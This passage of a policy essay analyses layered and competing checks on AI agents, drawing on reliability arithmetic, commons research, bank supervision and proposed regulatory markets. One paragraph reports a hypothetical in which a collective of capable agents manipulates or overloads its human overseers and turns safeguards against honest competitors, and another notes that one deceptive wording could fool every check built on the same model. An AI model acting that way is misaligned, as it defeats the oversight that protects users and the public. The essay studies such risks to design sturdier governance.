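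Economists have studied this arrangement as "polyarchy". *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) defines a polyarchy as an organisation that accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared polyarchies with hierarchies and thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible. Their conclusion concerns economic projects, where rejecting a good project can cost as much as backing a bad one. It also applies to agents' routine purchases, but not to acts that could gravely harm outsiders.

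Checks also block harmless acts by mistake. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA, which can launch an unsafe shuttle or hold back a safe one. If each of the three layers wrongly blocks 5% of harmless orders, cumulative approval blocks 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. That is about 1,430 of every 10,000 harmless orders, compared with 500 under a single layer. Staff who have to release so many by hand may stop reading them carefully, and the layers would then miss more harmful orders too.

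| Arrangement, if errors are independent | Harmful orders that succeed | Harmless orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 5% |
| Three layers, all must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three layers, any one can approve | 27.1% | about 0.01% |
| Three layers, two must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The last row shows a committee that decides by majority vote. It does better than the single layer in both columns, but it needs more organisation than the other arrangements. Somebody has to collect the three verdicts and make the outcome binding, so independent authorities do not form such a committee just by existing side by side.

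### When the checks fail together

The 0.1% figure also assumes that failures are independent. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) observe that backup components in engineering projects rarely fail independently, for example because they may be under the same strain. Using identical components saves the most on design, but one design error can then disable them all.

Engineers allow for such common-cause failures by splitting each layer's misses into two parts. Let β be the share that comes from a cause common to all the layers. Then all of them miss a harmful order together with probability β*p*, and the remaining misses are independent as before. Under cumulative approval the total is approximately

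β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

If a fifth of the misses have a common cause, this gives 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205, which is some twenty times the risk with independent layers. A fourth layer would only lower the total to about 0.0200, and no number of layers can bring it below 0.02. Halving the common share to a tenth would reduce the total to about 0.0107 with three layers. Once layers have faults in common, making them more different from one another reduces the risk far more than adding another layer.

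Nobody has measured β for the checks on AI agents, and the figure of a fifth is only an illustration. But β is likely to be substantial, because most agent products run on the same three families of models, so a program that checks an agent may well share the agent's blind spots. An attacker who finds a wording that deceives one of these models can use it against every layer built on that model. The comparison of 350 models mentioned earlier also suggests that β is substantial, but it can't be used to estimate β because it left out the cases in which only one model was wrong.

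The saving that Paté-Cornell and colleagues describe also applies here. A company that already pays for one model can use it for checking at little extra cost, whereas a second supplier means another contract and more testing. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model may also coordinate more easily, because their aims are less likely to diverge. But their similarity also makes them poor checks on one another.

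Human rule-makers can share blind spots too. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have all fitted AI into older categories such as products, infrastructure and online platforms. They cite a mapping of AI rules which found that most attention goes to systems already in use, after the main design decisions have been made. If all three regulators acted that late, they would not make up for one another's delay.

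Backups can also make people careless. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could reduce security in three ways. One fault could affect all the guards, each guard might leave the work to the others, and managers who felt safer might take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common faults.

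In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn added that extra guards might feel less valued as members of a team. But he argued that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

The arithmetic mostly supports Bunn. Suppose an order must pass three layers, and each becomes less careful because it relies on the other two. If their misses are independent, the three layers together still stop more harmful orders than one careful layer that misses 10%, as long as each misses less than about 46%. If a fifth of their misses have a common cause, the limit falls to about 37%.

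### What a central institution does well and badly

Experience with international organisations gives some idea of how a single authority might perform. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used it in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* to consider whether one global institution should coordinate, oversee or regulate AI. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. International trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

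One advantage of a central institution is political power. The WTO's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Without a centre, treaties can conflict with each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the replacement of ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to amend it.

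The other advantage of a single body is efficiency. Several bodies working on AI must each hire scarce experts and hold their own meetings. A poor country or a small campaign group may be able to follow one of them but not ten.

The main disadvantages of a single central authority are slowness and brittleness. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. AI companies could establish their own practices long before a treaty on that timetable took effect. Once an institution exists, the features that make it stable can also stop it from adapting. An ineffective institution that survives may block something better.

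A central institution can also end up with few members. Strict rules deter the leading AI states, whose membership it most needs, and rules lenient enough to attract them achieve little. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Participation is therefore an argument both for and against a single institution, which is easier to attend than several but may demand more of its members.

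Cihon and colleagues leave open whether one central body is better than many. They think a well-designed central body could be beneficial and a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation, and they recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. The article compares ways of organising diplomacy and appeared before companies used AI agents widely. A body that takes years to agree on a treaty might still operate an emergency stop quickly once the treaty is in force.

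One of their arguments for decentralisation is that a decentralised system would fail as badly as a central one only if all its institutions broke down or stopped adapting at once. Ostrom's coast example uses the same reasoning. The argument holds for the loss of a whole system of government, but much less for a single dangerous act, which can happen if just one institution is lenient.

### Capture of a central authority

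Capture happens when an authority comes to serve a private interest instead of the public. Cihon and colleagues argue that a single institution is easier to capture because lobbyists need to influence only one place. Their example is undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

They also raise the best objection, which is that powerful interests can afford to send representatives to every forum and smaller ones cannot. Having many centres therefore protects best against lobbies with limited means, and much less against the largest technology companies. A firm that can afford a guaranteed board seat at the Agentic AI Foundation can also pay engineers to attend the meetings of the other standards bodies.

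Tomašev and colleagues raise the newer possibility that the agents themselves might capture the central infrastructure. A sufficiently capable collective of agents might manipulate the human overseers of their proposed market, or send them more decisions than they could examine. It could then use the safeguards against honest competitors, for example by removing them from the market's central directory of identities. This risk concerns a future network of highly capable agents, and Tomašev and colleagues offer no complete solution. They want to prevent any one group of agents from accumulating too much computing power and to keep the people in charge accountable.

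Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also favour polycentric authority because they fear concentrated power. They regard some AI systems as centres of power in their own right, alongside the people, the state and companies, and want these four to check one another much as the branches of a constitutional government do. However, they call today's AI rules an incoherent patchwork, and they think somebody has to design checks and balances because simply having many rule-makers does not provide them.

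Small authorities abuse power as well. Ostrom warns of "local tyrannies", in which a leader or small elite changes the rules only to its own advantage, and of groups that exclude people on unfair grounds. The danger is greatest where leaving is hard, as it is for a supplier that makes nearly all its sales through one marketplace. Ostrom relies on larger governments and their courts to protect such people, so her defence of local authority depends on a reasonably fair authority above it.

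### Where layers add up and where they compete

The backup premise depends almost entirely on the form of approval. Local knowledge is valuable under either form, since a marketplace understands the valve trade whether or not anyone else must respect its decisions. Authorities can also learn from different rules under either form, as long as they exchange information.

Protection against capture also depends on whether approval is cumulative or alternative. Under cumulative approval, a corrupt marketplace cannot get a harmful order past the company and the developer, but it can block a competitor's honest orders. If approval is alternative, the marketplace can let the harmful order through, but the competitor can trade elsewhere. A central directory of identities is riskier than either arrangement because every layer relies on it, so its capture would be a common-cause failure.

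The purchasing agent faces a mixture of the two forms. Its orders must pass checks by the company and the model developer, and then by a marketplace. If each check independently misses 10% of harmful orders and there is only one marketplace, 0.1% of harmful orders pass all three. If the agent can try three marketplaces in turn, the figure rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.271, or about 0.27%. If the company can also choose among three model developers, it rises to about 0.73%, and higher still if operators look for the most lenient options.

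The marketplaces could remove their part of this increase by honouring one another's refusals, so that an order refused by one could not be placed with another. But this would also block more harmless orders from honest companies. If three separate marketplaces each wrongly refused 5% of harmless orders, hardly any of these orders would be refused by all three. If one refusal counted for all three, 5% of harmless orders would be blocked everywhere.

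## Evidence from water, forests, fisheries and policing

The calculations about layered checks used assumed error rates, because nobody has measured how often a marketplace or a developer misses a harmful order. Since the 1970s, however, researchers studying police forces and irrigation canals have compared places where many small authorities divide the work with places where one large authority does it all.

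### Small and large police departments

Around 1970, reformers wanted to merge America's suburban police departments into metropolitan forces, which they expected to give better service for the money. Elinor Ostrom and her students tested this in Indianapolis. They compared three small towns that had their own police with three similar neighbourhoods across the city boundary that relied on the city's much larger force. Interviewers asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how the police had responded and what they thought of the service. The small towns did better on most measures.

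Her team carried out further studies in Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. In Chicago, the team compared two poor, mostly Black villages with similar city neighbourhoods. The city spent far more on police per resident, yet the villagers reported service that was about as good. No large, centralised department in these studies outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across the whole set of measures.

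A survey of 80 metropolitan areas found that the best arrangement depended on the task. The most efficient departments in areas with many separate forces produced more police work from the same resources than their counterparts in areas with few. But radio communication and crime laboratories were more efficient where a few providers served everyone.

The survey also found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, so the police studies provide almost no evidence that overlapping authorities catch one another's mistakes. They are good evidence for the value of local knowledge and of small authorities working side by side.

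Resident surveys can also miss the harm that a small department does to people with little influence over it. In 2015 the US Department of Justice found that the police in Ferguson, one of dozens of small municipalities around St. Louis, had put revenue from fines ahead of public safety. Having many separate employers also makes it easier for a dismissed officer to find another job, much as an AI agent banned from one marketplace can move to another. The legal scholars Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport found that officers fired in Florida tended to move to smaller agencies with less money and were more likely than other new recruits to be fired again.

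### Farmers and officials in Nepal

Irrigation in Nepal allows a more direct comparison because farmers run some canals and a government agency runs others. Wai Fung Lam, a political scientist who worked with Ostrom, compared the two on the canals' physical condition, the water reaching farmers at the far end in different seasons, and harvest size. After he allowed for environmental differences, the farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three. Later researchers confirmed that farmer-run systems performed better, using a database that had grown to 229 systems.

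Farmers on these canals meet regularly, write their own agreements, appoint monitors and punish those who break the rules. A simple dam of stones and branches washes out often, and the farmers nearest to it cannot rebuild it alone. They have a reason to leave water for the farmers at the far end of the canal, whose labour they will need after the next flood. When an agency builds a permanent concrete dam, the farmers upstream largely lose that reason and can take what they want.

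Nobody assigned canals to farmers or officials at random, so communities that already cooperated well may have been more likely to run their own. Evidence from outside Nepal is also less clear. In an earlier collection of case studies from several countries, 18 of 25 farmer-run systems (72%) performed well. The published figures for agency-run systems conflict, with one giving 7 of 12 (58%) and another giving 40%. The 58% figure would make the gap fairly small.

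### Bali before and after the new planting schedule

In Bali, the same rice fields went from one system of governance to another and back. Farmers there belong to local irrigation groups called *subaks*, and groups that share a water source also share a temple. The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing found that the meetings and rituals at these temples set the planting dates for fields along whole stretches of a river.

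The dates matter because rice farmers need to share water and control pests, which call for opposite planting schedules. If neighbouring groups plant at different times, they do not all need water at once, but pests can move from field to field throughout the year. If they plant and harvest together, the pests starve while the fields lie fallow, but everyone needs water in the same weeks. The temples coordinated planting within areas large enough to control pests and staggered it between areas so that there was enough water.

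In the 1970s the Indonesian government promoted new, fast-growing varieties of rice and urged farmers to plant as often as they could. Many farmers abandoned the temple schedule, and water shortages and severe pest outbreaks followed. By the mid-1980s farmers in many places had gone back to planting together.

Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer then simulated 172 *subaks* on two rivers. Each simulated group copied the planting dates of whichever neighbour had the best harvest. The groups soon formed clusters that planted together, much like the real temple network, and harvests rose. Coordination could arise without a central planner if each group could see its neighbours' results.

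The history alone does not prove that the new schedule caused the losses, because farmers changed their seeds, fertilisers and pesticides at the same time. Some historians and anthropologists also think that Balinese kings had more influence over irrigation than Lansing allows. But the simulation explains why a rule that looked sensible for each field did badly for the whole river.

### Forests, and a rule that few inspectors enforced

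The evidence from forests gives less support to either side, because monitoring mattered more than ownership. One study compared 76 government-protected forests with 87 forests on public, private or communal land with other uses, across several countries. Foresters rated vegetation density on a five-point scale, and there was no statistical difference between the two groups. Another study, of 178 groups of forest users, found a strong link between how much a group monitored its forest and how dense the forest was, even among groups without a formal organisation.

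A field experiment in Colombia suggests that a weakly enforced central rule can restrain people less than talking among themselves does. Villagers who depended on local forests played a game in which each chose how long to spend harvesting trees. After ten rounds, players in five villages could talk face to face before choosing. Players in five other villages got a new rule that limited each of them to the harvesting time that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for going over. The villagers with the rule harvested more than those who could only talk.

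Inspection rates this low are realistic in poor rural areas, so the result is evidence against announcing a limit that officials can hardly enforce. It does not show how villagers would behave under a limit with frequent inspections.

### How well the design principles hold up

Single comparisons like these can mislead, so several teams have looked for patterns across many cases. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies of Ostrom's eight principles. The studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Most of the criticism came from theoretical work, which averaged 2.33.

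For each of 77 cases, they then recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. Many case studies lacked some of this information, so the totals differ from row to row.

| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
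| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Government accepts users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Rule-making takes place in nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Nesting has the weakest support of all the principles. It was present in 87% of successes but also in 65% of failures. If nesting made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The presence of accountable monitors distinguishes successes from failures far better, although the table includes only nine failures for that principle.

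Recommending layered authority for agents on the basis of Ostrom's principles means relying on nesting, the principle with the least evidence behind it. Nesting may still be useful, because a yes-or-no entry does not record how well the layers worked together. A community may have a larger body above it that ignores it or gets in its way.

Cox and colleagues also had no data on large systems. They thought it plausible that nesting, fair sharing of costs and ways to settle disputes would help at higher levels of government, but were unsure whether the principles apply there. They also warn of reverse causation. One study of 95 Himalayan forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already degraded.

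### Which principles matter together

A principle may help only in combination with others. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases, 39 successes and 30 failures. They used a stricter test, under which a community with a healthy resource but serious conflict did not count as a success. They also split three of the principles in two, making eleven in total. Successful cases had 8.7 of the eleven on average and failures had 4.3. Every case with at least ten was a success.

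The study compared whole sets of principles, rather than estimating each principle's effect separately, to find out which combinations mattered. Three principles stood out across irrigation, fishing and forestry: rules that suit local conditions, benefits in proportion to what each user contributes, and graduated sanctions. Nesting mattered less. Among the irrigation and forestry cases with complete information, some succeeded with every principle except nesting, and others with every principle except a say for users in the rules.

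The importance of other principles depended on the resource. Clear membership mattered most for resources that move around, such as tuna, because nobody can watch the whole sea. Monitoring mattered more for resources that stay within a forest or canal.

These findings are less certain than the averages suggest. Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and the most important combinations of principles changed when Baggio and colleagues filled the gaps with different assumptions. Their measure of success also depended partly on whether users took part in decisions and were treated fairly. Two of the principles concern participation and fair shares, so some of the link between the principles and success may come from how success was defined.

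### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico, and 30 tribal nations have an interest in it. Its users have struggled to agree on taking less water, even though they have nearly everything that advocates of polycentric authority ask for, including courts, written agreements, local water districts and a century of dealings between the same states.

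The trouble began with the 1922 compact, which allocated 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the upstream states and the same amount to the downstream states. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) A 1944 treaty allocated another 1.5 million to Mexico, bringing the total to 16.5 million. Since 2000 the river's flow has averaged only about 12.5 million a year.

The states did agree on rules for shortages in 2007 and on further cuts in 2019, but neither agreement closed the gap. In June 2022, with the two largest reservoirs near record lows, the federal government gave the states about two months to agree on cuts of 2 to 4 million acre-feet, and they missed the deadline. In May 2023 the three downstream states offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, and the federal government agreed to pay for most of the savings.

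The 2007 rules expire at the end of 2026. The downstream states have offered substantial cuts but want the upstream states to share any further cuts. The upstream states reply that they already use less than their share and get less water when snowfall is low. The seven states missed federal deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026 for an outline of new rules. In January 2026 the Interior Department published several sets of rules for public comment so that it could act without an agreement. Its authority over water deliveries is much stronger downstream than upstream, and any large cut it imposed would probably be challenged in court.

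Each state can hold out for better terms while the reservoirs fall. The river's shortage develops slowly, and heavy snow in 2023 gave the states more time. A fault that spread between AI agents within hours would leave no time for negotiation.

### A central limit that worked and one that failed

A firm central limit can help a fishery recover, as it did on Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England. To protect cod, haddock and flounder, the US government closed three areas there in December 1994, about 17,000 square kilometres in all, to boats that drag nets or dredges along the bottom. The clearest gain was in scallops, whose total weight inside the closed areas had risen about fourteenfold by 1998, according to federal scientists. The government then reopened parts of the areas under strict limits and tracked the scallop boats by satellite.

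The conditions were favourable because scallops hardly move, so those inside the closed areas stayed protected, and because the authorities could see which boats entered. Cod, however, swim in and out of closed areas, and those on Georges Bank remained badly depleted.

Further north, one of the worst collapses in the history of fishing happened under a central authority. Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast in 1977, and its fisheries department set a yearly catch limit for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Government scientists estimated the number of cod partly from the catches of large offshore trawlers. These catches stayed high as the stock shrank, because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups and the trawlers became better at finding them.

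Inshore fishers, who waited for the cod to come to fixed traps near the coast, saw the decline earlier. By the mid-1980s they were complaining of poor catches and small fish, but the department gave more weight to its own estimates and kept the limit too high. In July 1992 it had to close the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. Canada formally ended the closure in 2024. Unusually cold water and foreign fleets fishing just beyond the boundary also contributed to the collapse.

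The department managed the entire stock using one mistaken estimate, which is the danger Ostrom describes in her example of the divided coast. But dividing the stock among several independent authorities might not have saved it, because cod migrate and each authority would have had a reason to let its own boats catch them first. Only a body with power over the whole fishery could close it at once, as the Canadian government eventually did. Better information from below would have helped the department more than rival authorities would.

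### What the research lacks

The cases so far favour local control in some places and central control in others, and the wider literature is also mixed. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, found 179 empirical articles published between 2006 and 2020 and read 112 of them in depth. Nearly a dozen reported that having many centres helped people experiment and learn. At least a dozen found that coordination took more resources with many centres, at least eight found weak accountability, and at least seven found that marginalised groups could be excluded.

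Baldwin and colleagues wanted to find out why polycentric governance succeeds in some places and fails in others, but they could not compare the cases systematically. The articles used key terms differently, often left it unclear what was supposed to cause what, and rarely described the circumstances in enough detail.

Most of the 179 articles also covered two years or less, which is a serious gap because the main advantage claimed for polycentric governance is that it adapts. A two-year study of northern cod in the early 1980s could have reported a well-run fishery, years before the stock collapsed.

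One of the few long-term comparisons covers lobster fishing in Maine and Nova Scotia. In Maine, fishers could change the rules based on how well the rules had worked. In Nova Scotia they had less opportunity to do this, and governance there declined over time. On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, by contrast, a long-term study found that many small adjustments had added up to unintended changes that made the system worse.

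The choice of cases may also distort the evidence. Baldwin and colleagues note that scholars wrote about places that interested them rather than a representative sample. If villages that saved their forests attract more researchers than villages that lost them, self-government will look more successful than it is. Nobody has measured the size of this bias, but successes outnumber failures in the collections of Cox and Baggio.

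### Whether agent ecosystems meet the conditions

The lasting community systems share several conditions. Researchers have not established which are essential, but each can be checked against how agents work today.

A canal changes little over decades, so farmers can try a rule, see how the next harvest turns out and adjust the rule. Rule-makers for AI agents have less time, because operators can switch to new models before anyone has properly tested a rule on the old ones. Rules about who pays for an unauthorised order should last longer, because they do not depend on how the agent works.

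**Known members.** Irrigators know who is entitled to water, but most AI agents have no stable identifier. The fisheries evidence suggests that this matters a great deal. Communities whose boats follow moving fish across open water cannot watch every place, so they rely on knowing who may fish. Agents that move between websites are just as hard to follow. Members are known when a company registers all its own agents, or when a buying group admits only agents of firms that have signed its contract.

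**Visible use.** On a shared canal, a farmer can see whether a neighbour's gate is open. Monitoring of agents could be more complete than any canal guard's, because software can record every request and payment. But each marketplace keeps its own records, so no one can see use across several marketplaces unless the marketplaces pool their records.

**Repeated dealings.** Villagers who cheat have to face the same neighbours next season, but an agent can finish a task, disappear and return under a new name. The companies behind agents usually stay longer, and a parts buyer that needs the same supplier next month has a reason to honour its agent's deals. So this condition can hold for principals when it fails for agents, provided the supplier can tell which company an agent belongs to. The Colorado River also shows that even a century of repeated dealings doesn't guarantee agreement.

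**Dependence on the resource and on one another.** Nepal's farmers cooperated partly because none could repair the dam alone. Cox and colleagues cite research finding that farmers with closer links to cities and markets cooperated less, perhaps because they had other ways to earn a living. Agents nearly always have such alternatives, since an operator can move an agent to another marketplace within minutes.

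A buying group of a dozen firms that trade through one marketplace could meet all of these conditions except slow change, as long as the firms depend on that marketplace. On the open internet, agents of unidentified principals can deal with each other once and never again, and the evidence from canals and forests gives little reason to expect self-government to work there.

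## Forum shopping and competition in laxity

An operator that can move its agent to another marketplace within minutes can also change the rules the agent works under. Forum shopping means choosing the rule-maker whose rules suit the chooser best. Rule-makers may respond with competition in laxity, lowering their demands to attract or keep those they regulate. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, used the phrase in 1974 when criticising the country's divided system of bank regulators.

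Forum shopping and competition in laxity can each occur without the other. A tax-funded ministry loses no fees when a firm moves abroad, so it may leave its rules unchanged. A marketplace may relax its checks because a large customer threatens to leave. If the customer then stays, the effect would not appear in a count of actual moves.

Choosing between forums is often harmless. The company behind the purchasing agent might move to a marketplace that specialises in industrial parts, where the staff know the valve trade and block fewer honest orders. The company saves money and its suppliers are as safe as before. But if it moves because the new marketplace never checks whether an agent has authority to order, suppliers may ship goods that the company refuses to pay for. The choice is legitimate if the people exposed to the risk are as well protected as before, or have agreed to the change.

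Forum shopping also differs from escaping rules altogether, because the operator still answers to a rule-maker that can investigate it and tighten the rules later.

### What makes an operator switch

Suppose an operator earns 100 a year under either of two rule-makers. Complying with the strict one costs 20 and complying with the lax one costs 5. Switching to the lax one costs 10 in new contracts and software changes. In the first year, the operator keeps 80 if it stays with the strict rule-maker and 100 − 5 − 10 = 85 if it switches, so it switches.

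Now suppose that buyers who account for 30 of the operator's revenue refuse agents approved by the lax body. The operator would earn only 100 − 30 − 5 = 65 under that body, even before paying to switch, so it stays with its current one.

In general, let *s* be the cost of the strict rules, *l* the cost of the lax ones, *k* the cost of switching and *b* the revenue lost to refusals. An operator that looks one year ahead switches if

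*s* − *l* > *k* + *b*.

With the figures above, the operator would pay 10 once to switch and save 15 every year, so the refusals needed to keep it where it is depend on how far ahead it plans. Over one year, refusals worth slightly more than 5 would be enough. Over three years, it would save 45 in total, so refusals would have to exceed about 11.7 a year. The threshold approaches 15 a year as the operator plans further ahead.

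If no buyers refuse and operators look one year ahead, the strict rule-maker can keep the operator by cutting the cost of its rules from 20 to 15. If the lax body then cuts its own from 5 to 2, the strict one has to cut to 12. Once the lax body demands nothing, the strict one can impose rules costing at most 10, the cost of switching. If buyers worth 30 refuse, that limit rises to 40.

Cost is only a rough measure of protection, since an expensive rule can be useless. The model also depends on why buyers refuse. A supplier has good reason to turn away agents whose orders go unpaid, but little reason to turn away an agent that pays on time and spreads malware to strangers. When the harm falls on outsiders, *b* may be close to zero unless a law makes buyers refuse.

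### Banks with two supervisors

Banking offers better evidence than AI, because American banks have long had a choice of supervisor. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of these banks the two alternate examinations. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors treated the same bank under the same rules. Because the rotation followed a fixed timetable, banks in trouble could not arrange to be examined by the more lenient supervisor.

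Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examination. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance.

The rotation makes this strong evidence that identical rules can be strict or lax depending on who applies them. It is weaker evidence of competition in laxity, because Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. They found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

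Evidence on banks that switched supervisors bears more directly on competition. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014) that regulators tended to rate newly arrived banks better than similar banks they already supervised. The best-known case is Countrywide, a large mortgage lender whose bank gave up its national charter in March 2007 and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide was soon in deep trouble, and Bank of America bought it in 2008.

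The move can't explain most of Countrywide's losses, because Countrywide had made many of the bad loans earlier. Still, Congress thought the arrangement dangerous enough to abolish the agency in its 2010 reform of financial regulation. The same law generally stopped banks under a serious enforcement order from changing charter unless the regulators concerned agreed to a plan to address the problem. Agent marketplaces have no equivalent rule, so an operator can leave during an investigation.

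### Firms that choose a standards body

Forum shoppers do not always choose the most lenient body. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole (2006) considered a firm that wants others to adopt its technology. A friendly standards body will approve the technology more readily, but a demanding body's approval persuades more users. The firm therefore picks the friendliest body whose approval still convinces enough users.

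A firm with an obviously good technology can go to a standards body that is friendly to technology owners, but a firm with a doubtful one needs a more demanding body or has to offer users something in return, such as cheap licences. Lerner, Tirole and Benjamin Chiao later tested this theory on roughly 60 standards bodies in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007). Friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions from technology owners, and better standards tended to come from the friendlier bodies. These are correlations, but they fit the theory.

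Users have the same role here as the buyers worth 30 in the switching model. They have to know how demanding each body is and care about the quality it certifies. Engineers plausibly do both when choosing a technical standard that their own products will depend on, but a shopper whose agent carries an approval badge will seldom know who issued it.

### The choices open to an agent's operator

Operators of agents can shop for a protocol, a marketplace, a model developer and a jurisdiction. No study has measured how often they do. The table applies the model to each choice.

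| Choice | Cost of switching | Who might refuse the agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | High, because both sides must use the same one | Every service that supports only the old protocol |
| Marketplace | Low | Suppliers, if they know how the marketplace admits agents |
| Model developer | Low where the product offers several models | Marketplaces, if they can tell which model the agent uses |
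| Jurisdiction | High for staff and offices, lower for rented computers | States where the operator's customers live |

An operator will rarely abandon the Model Context Protocol for one with looser rules, because few services would then work with its agent. Forum shopping happens earlier, when firms choose which standards body to send a proposal to. Marketplaces face more pressure to loosen their checks, because they earn money from the agents they admit, their customers can leave easily, and suppliers have trouble comparing one marketplace's checks with another's.

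A marketplace also has to know which agents run on a poorly supervised model before it can refuse them. Few agents publish a stable identifier, so it often would not know, and *b* would then be zero however much it wanted to exclude them.

Developers cannot always avoid a law by moving abroad, because it can apply wherever they do business. From January 2027 the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a disclosure statement from any large developer that develops, deploys or operates an advanced model even partly in the state. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad would still have to file one if it continued to serve Illinois.

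### Making a market of regulators

Some proposals treat competition among rule-makers as a benefit. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield sets out a plan for "regulatory markets" that she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

A regulatory market would work in four steps:

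1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing methods already do.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which turns the outcome into technical requirements and tests.
3. Every AI developer has to sign up with one of these regulators and stay in good standing. It can choose which.
4. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the outcome, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any that do not.

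Hadfield argues that governments do not know enough to write detailed technical rules for AI, so they leave the details to industry, which ends up deciding how much risk the public should bear. Under her plan, elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and private regulators would compete to find the cheapest reliable way of keeping within that limit. These regulators could raise investment and hire experts whom a ministry can't afford.

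The existing body closest to the private regulators Hadfield proposes is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. It has no competitors, whereas Hadfield wants several regulators, partly because a government can more credibly threaten to close one if its clients can move to another.

She accepts that a private regulator will want to please its clients, but argues that the threat of losing its government licence limits this, because its market share would then fall to zero. Rival regulators would also have a reason to report one that cheated. She claims that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators, and may well be less likely.

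The threat of losing its licence deters a private regulator more if the government would notice laxity quickly. If laxity earns the regulator an extra 10 a year and its licence is worth 100, laxity is profitable unless the yearly chance of losing the licence exceeds 10%. The government may be able to make the chance that high for self-driving cars, because accidents are frequent enough to count. Doing so for biological weapons is much harder. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1% under lax oversight and 0.1% under strict oversight, a lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of collecting its extra income for ten years without a disaster.

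The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' tests as well as their results, which requires some of the knowledge it lacks. Hadfield herself says that a science of evaluating AI still has to be built. But there would be fewer private regulators than firms they oversee, and the government could demand any data it wanted as a condition of the licence.

Another of her conditions is that developers can take their data with them, so that they can change regulator easily. This encourages competition, but in the switching model it also lowers *k*, which reduces how much a strict regulator can demand before its clients leave. Easy switching is therefore safe only to the extent that the government's own minimum holds.

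### Auditors in California and Illinois

California considered a bill that would have created something close to a regulatory market. In the original version, as summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise.

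That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and victims would have had no say in the choice. The safeguards against this were weak. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the Attorney General could not have modified a certifier's plan, and applicants would have audited their own independence from industry.

The legislature dropped the presumption. The final text, signed in September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Hiring one is voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor carried out an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not decisive.

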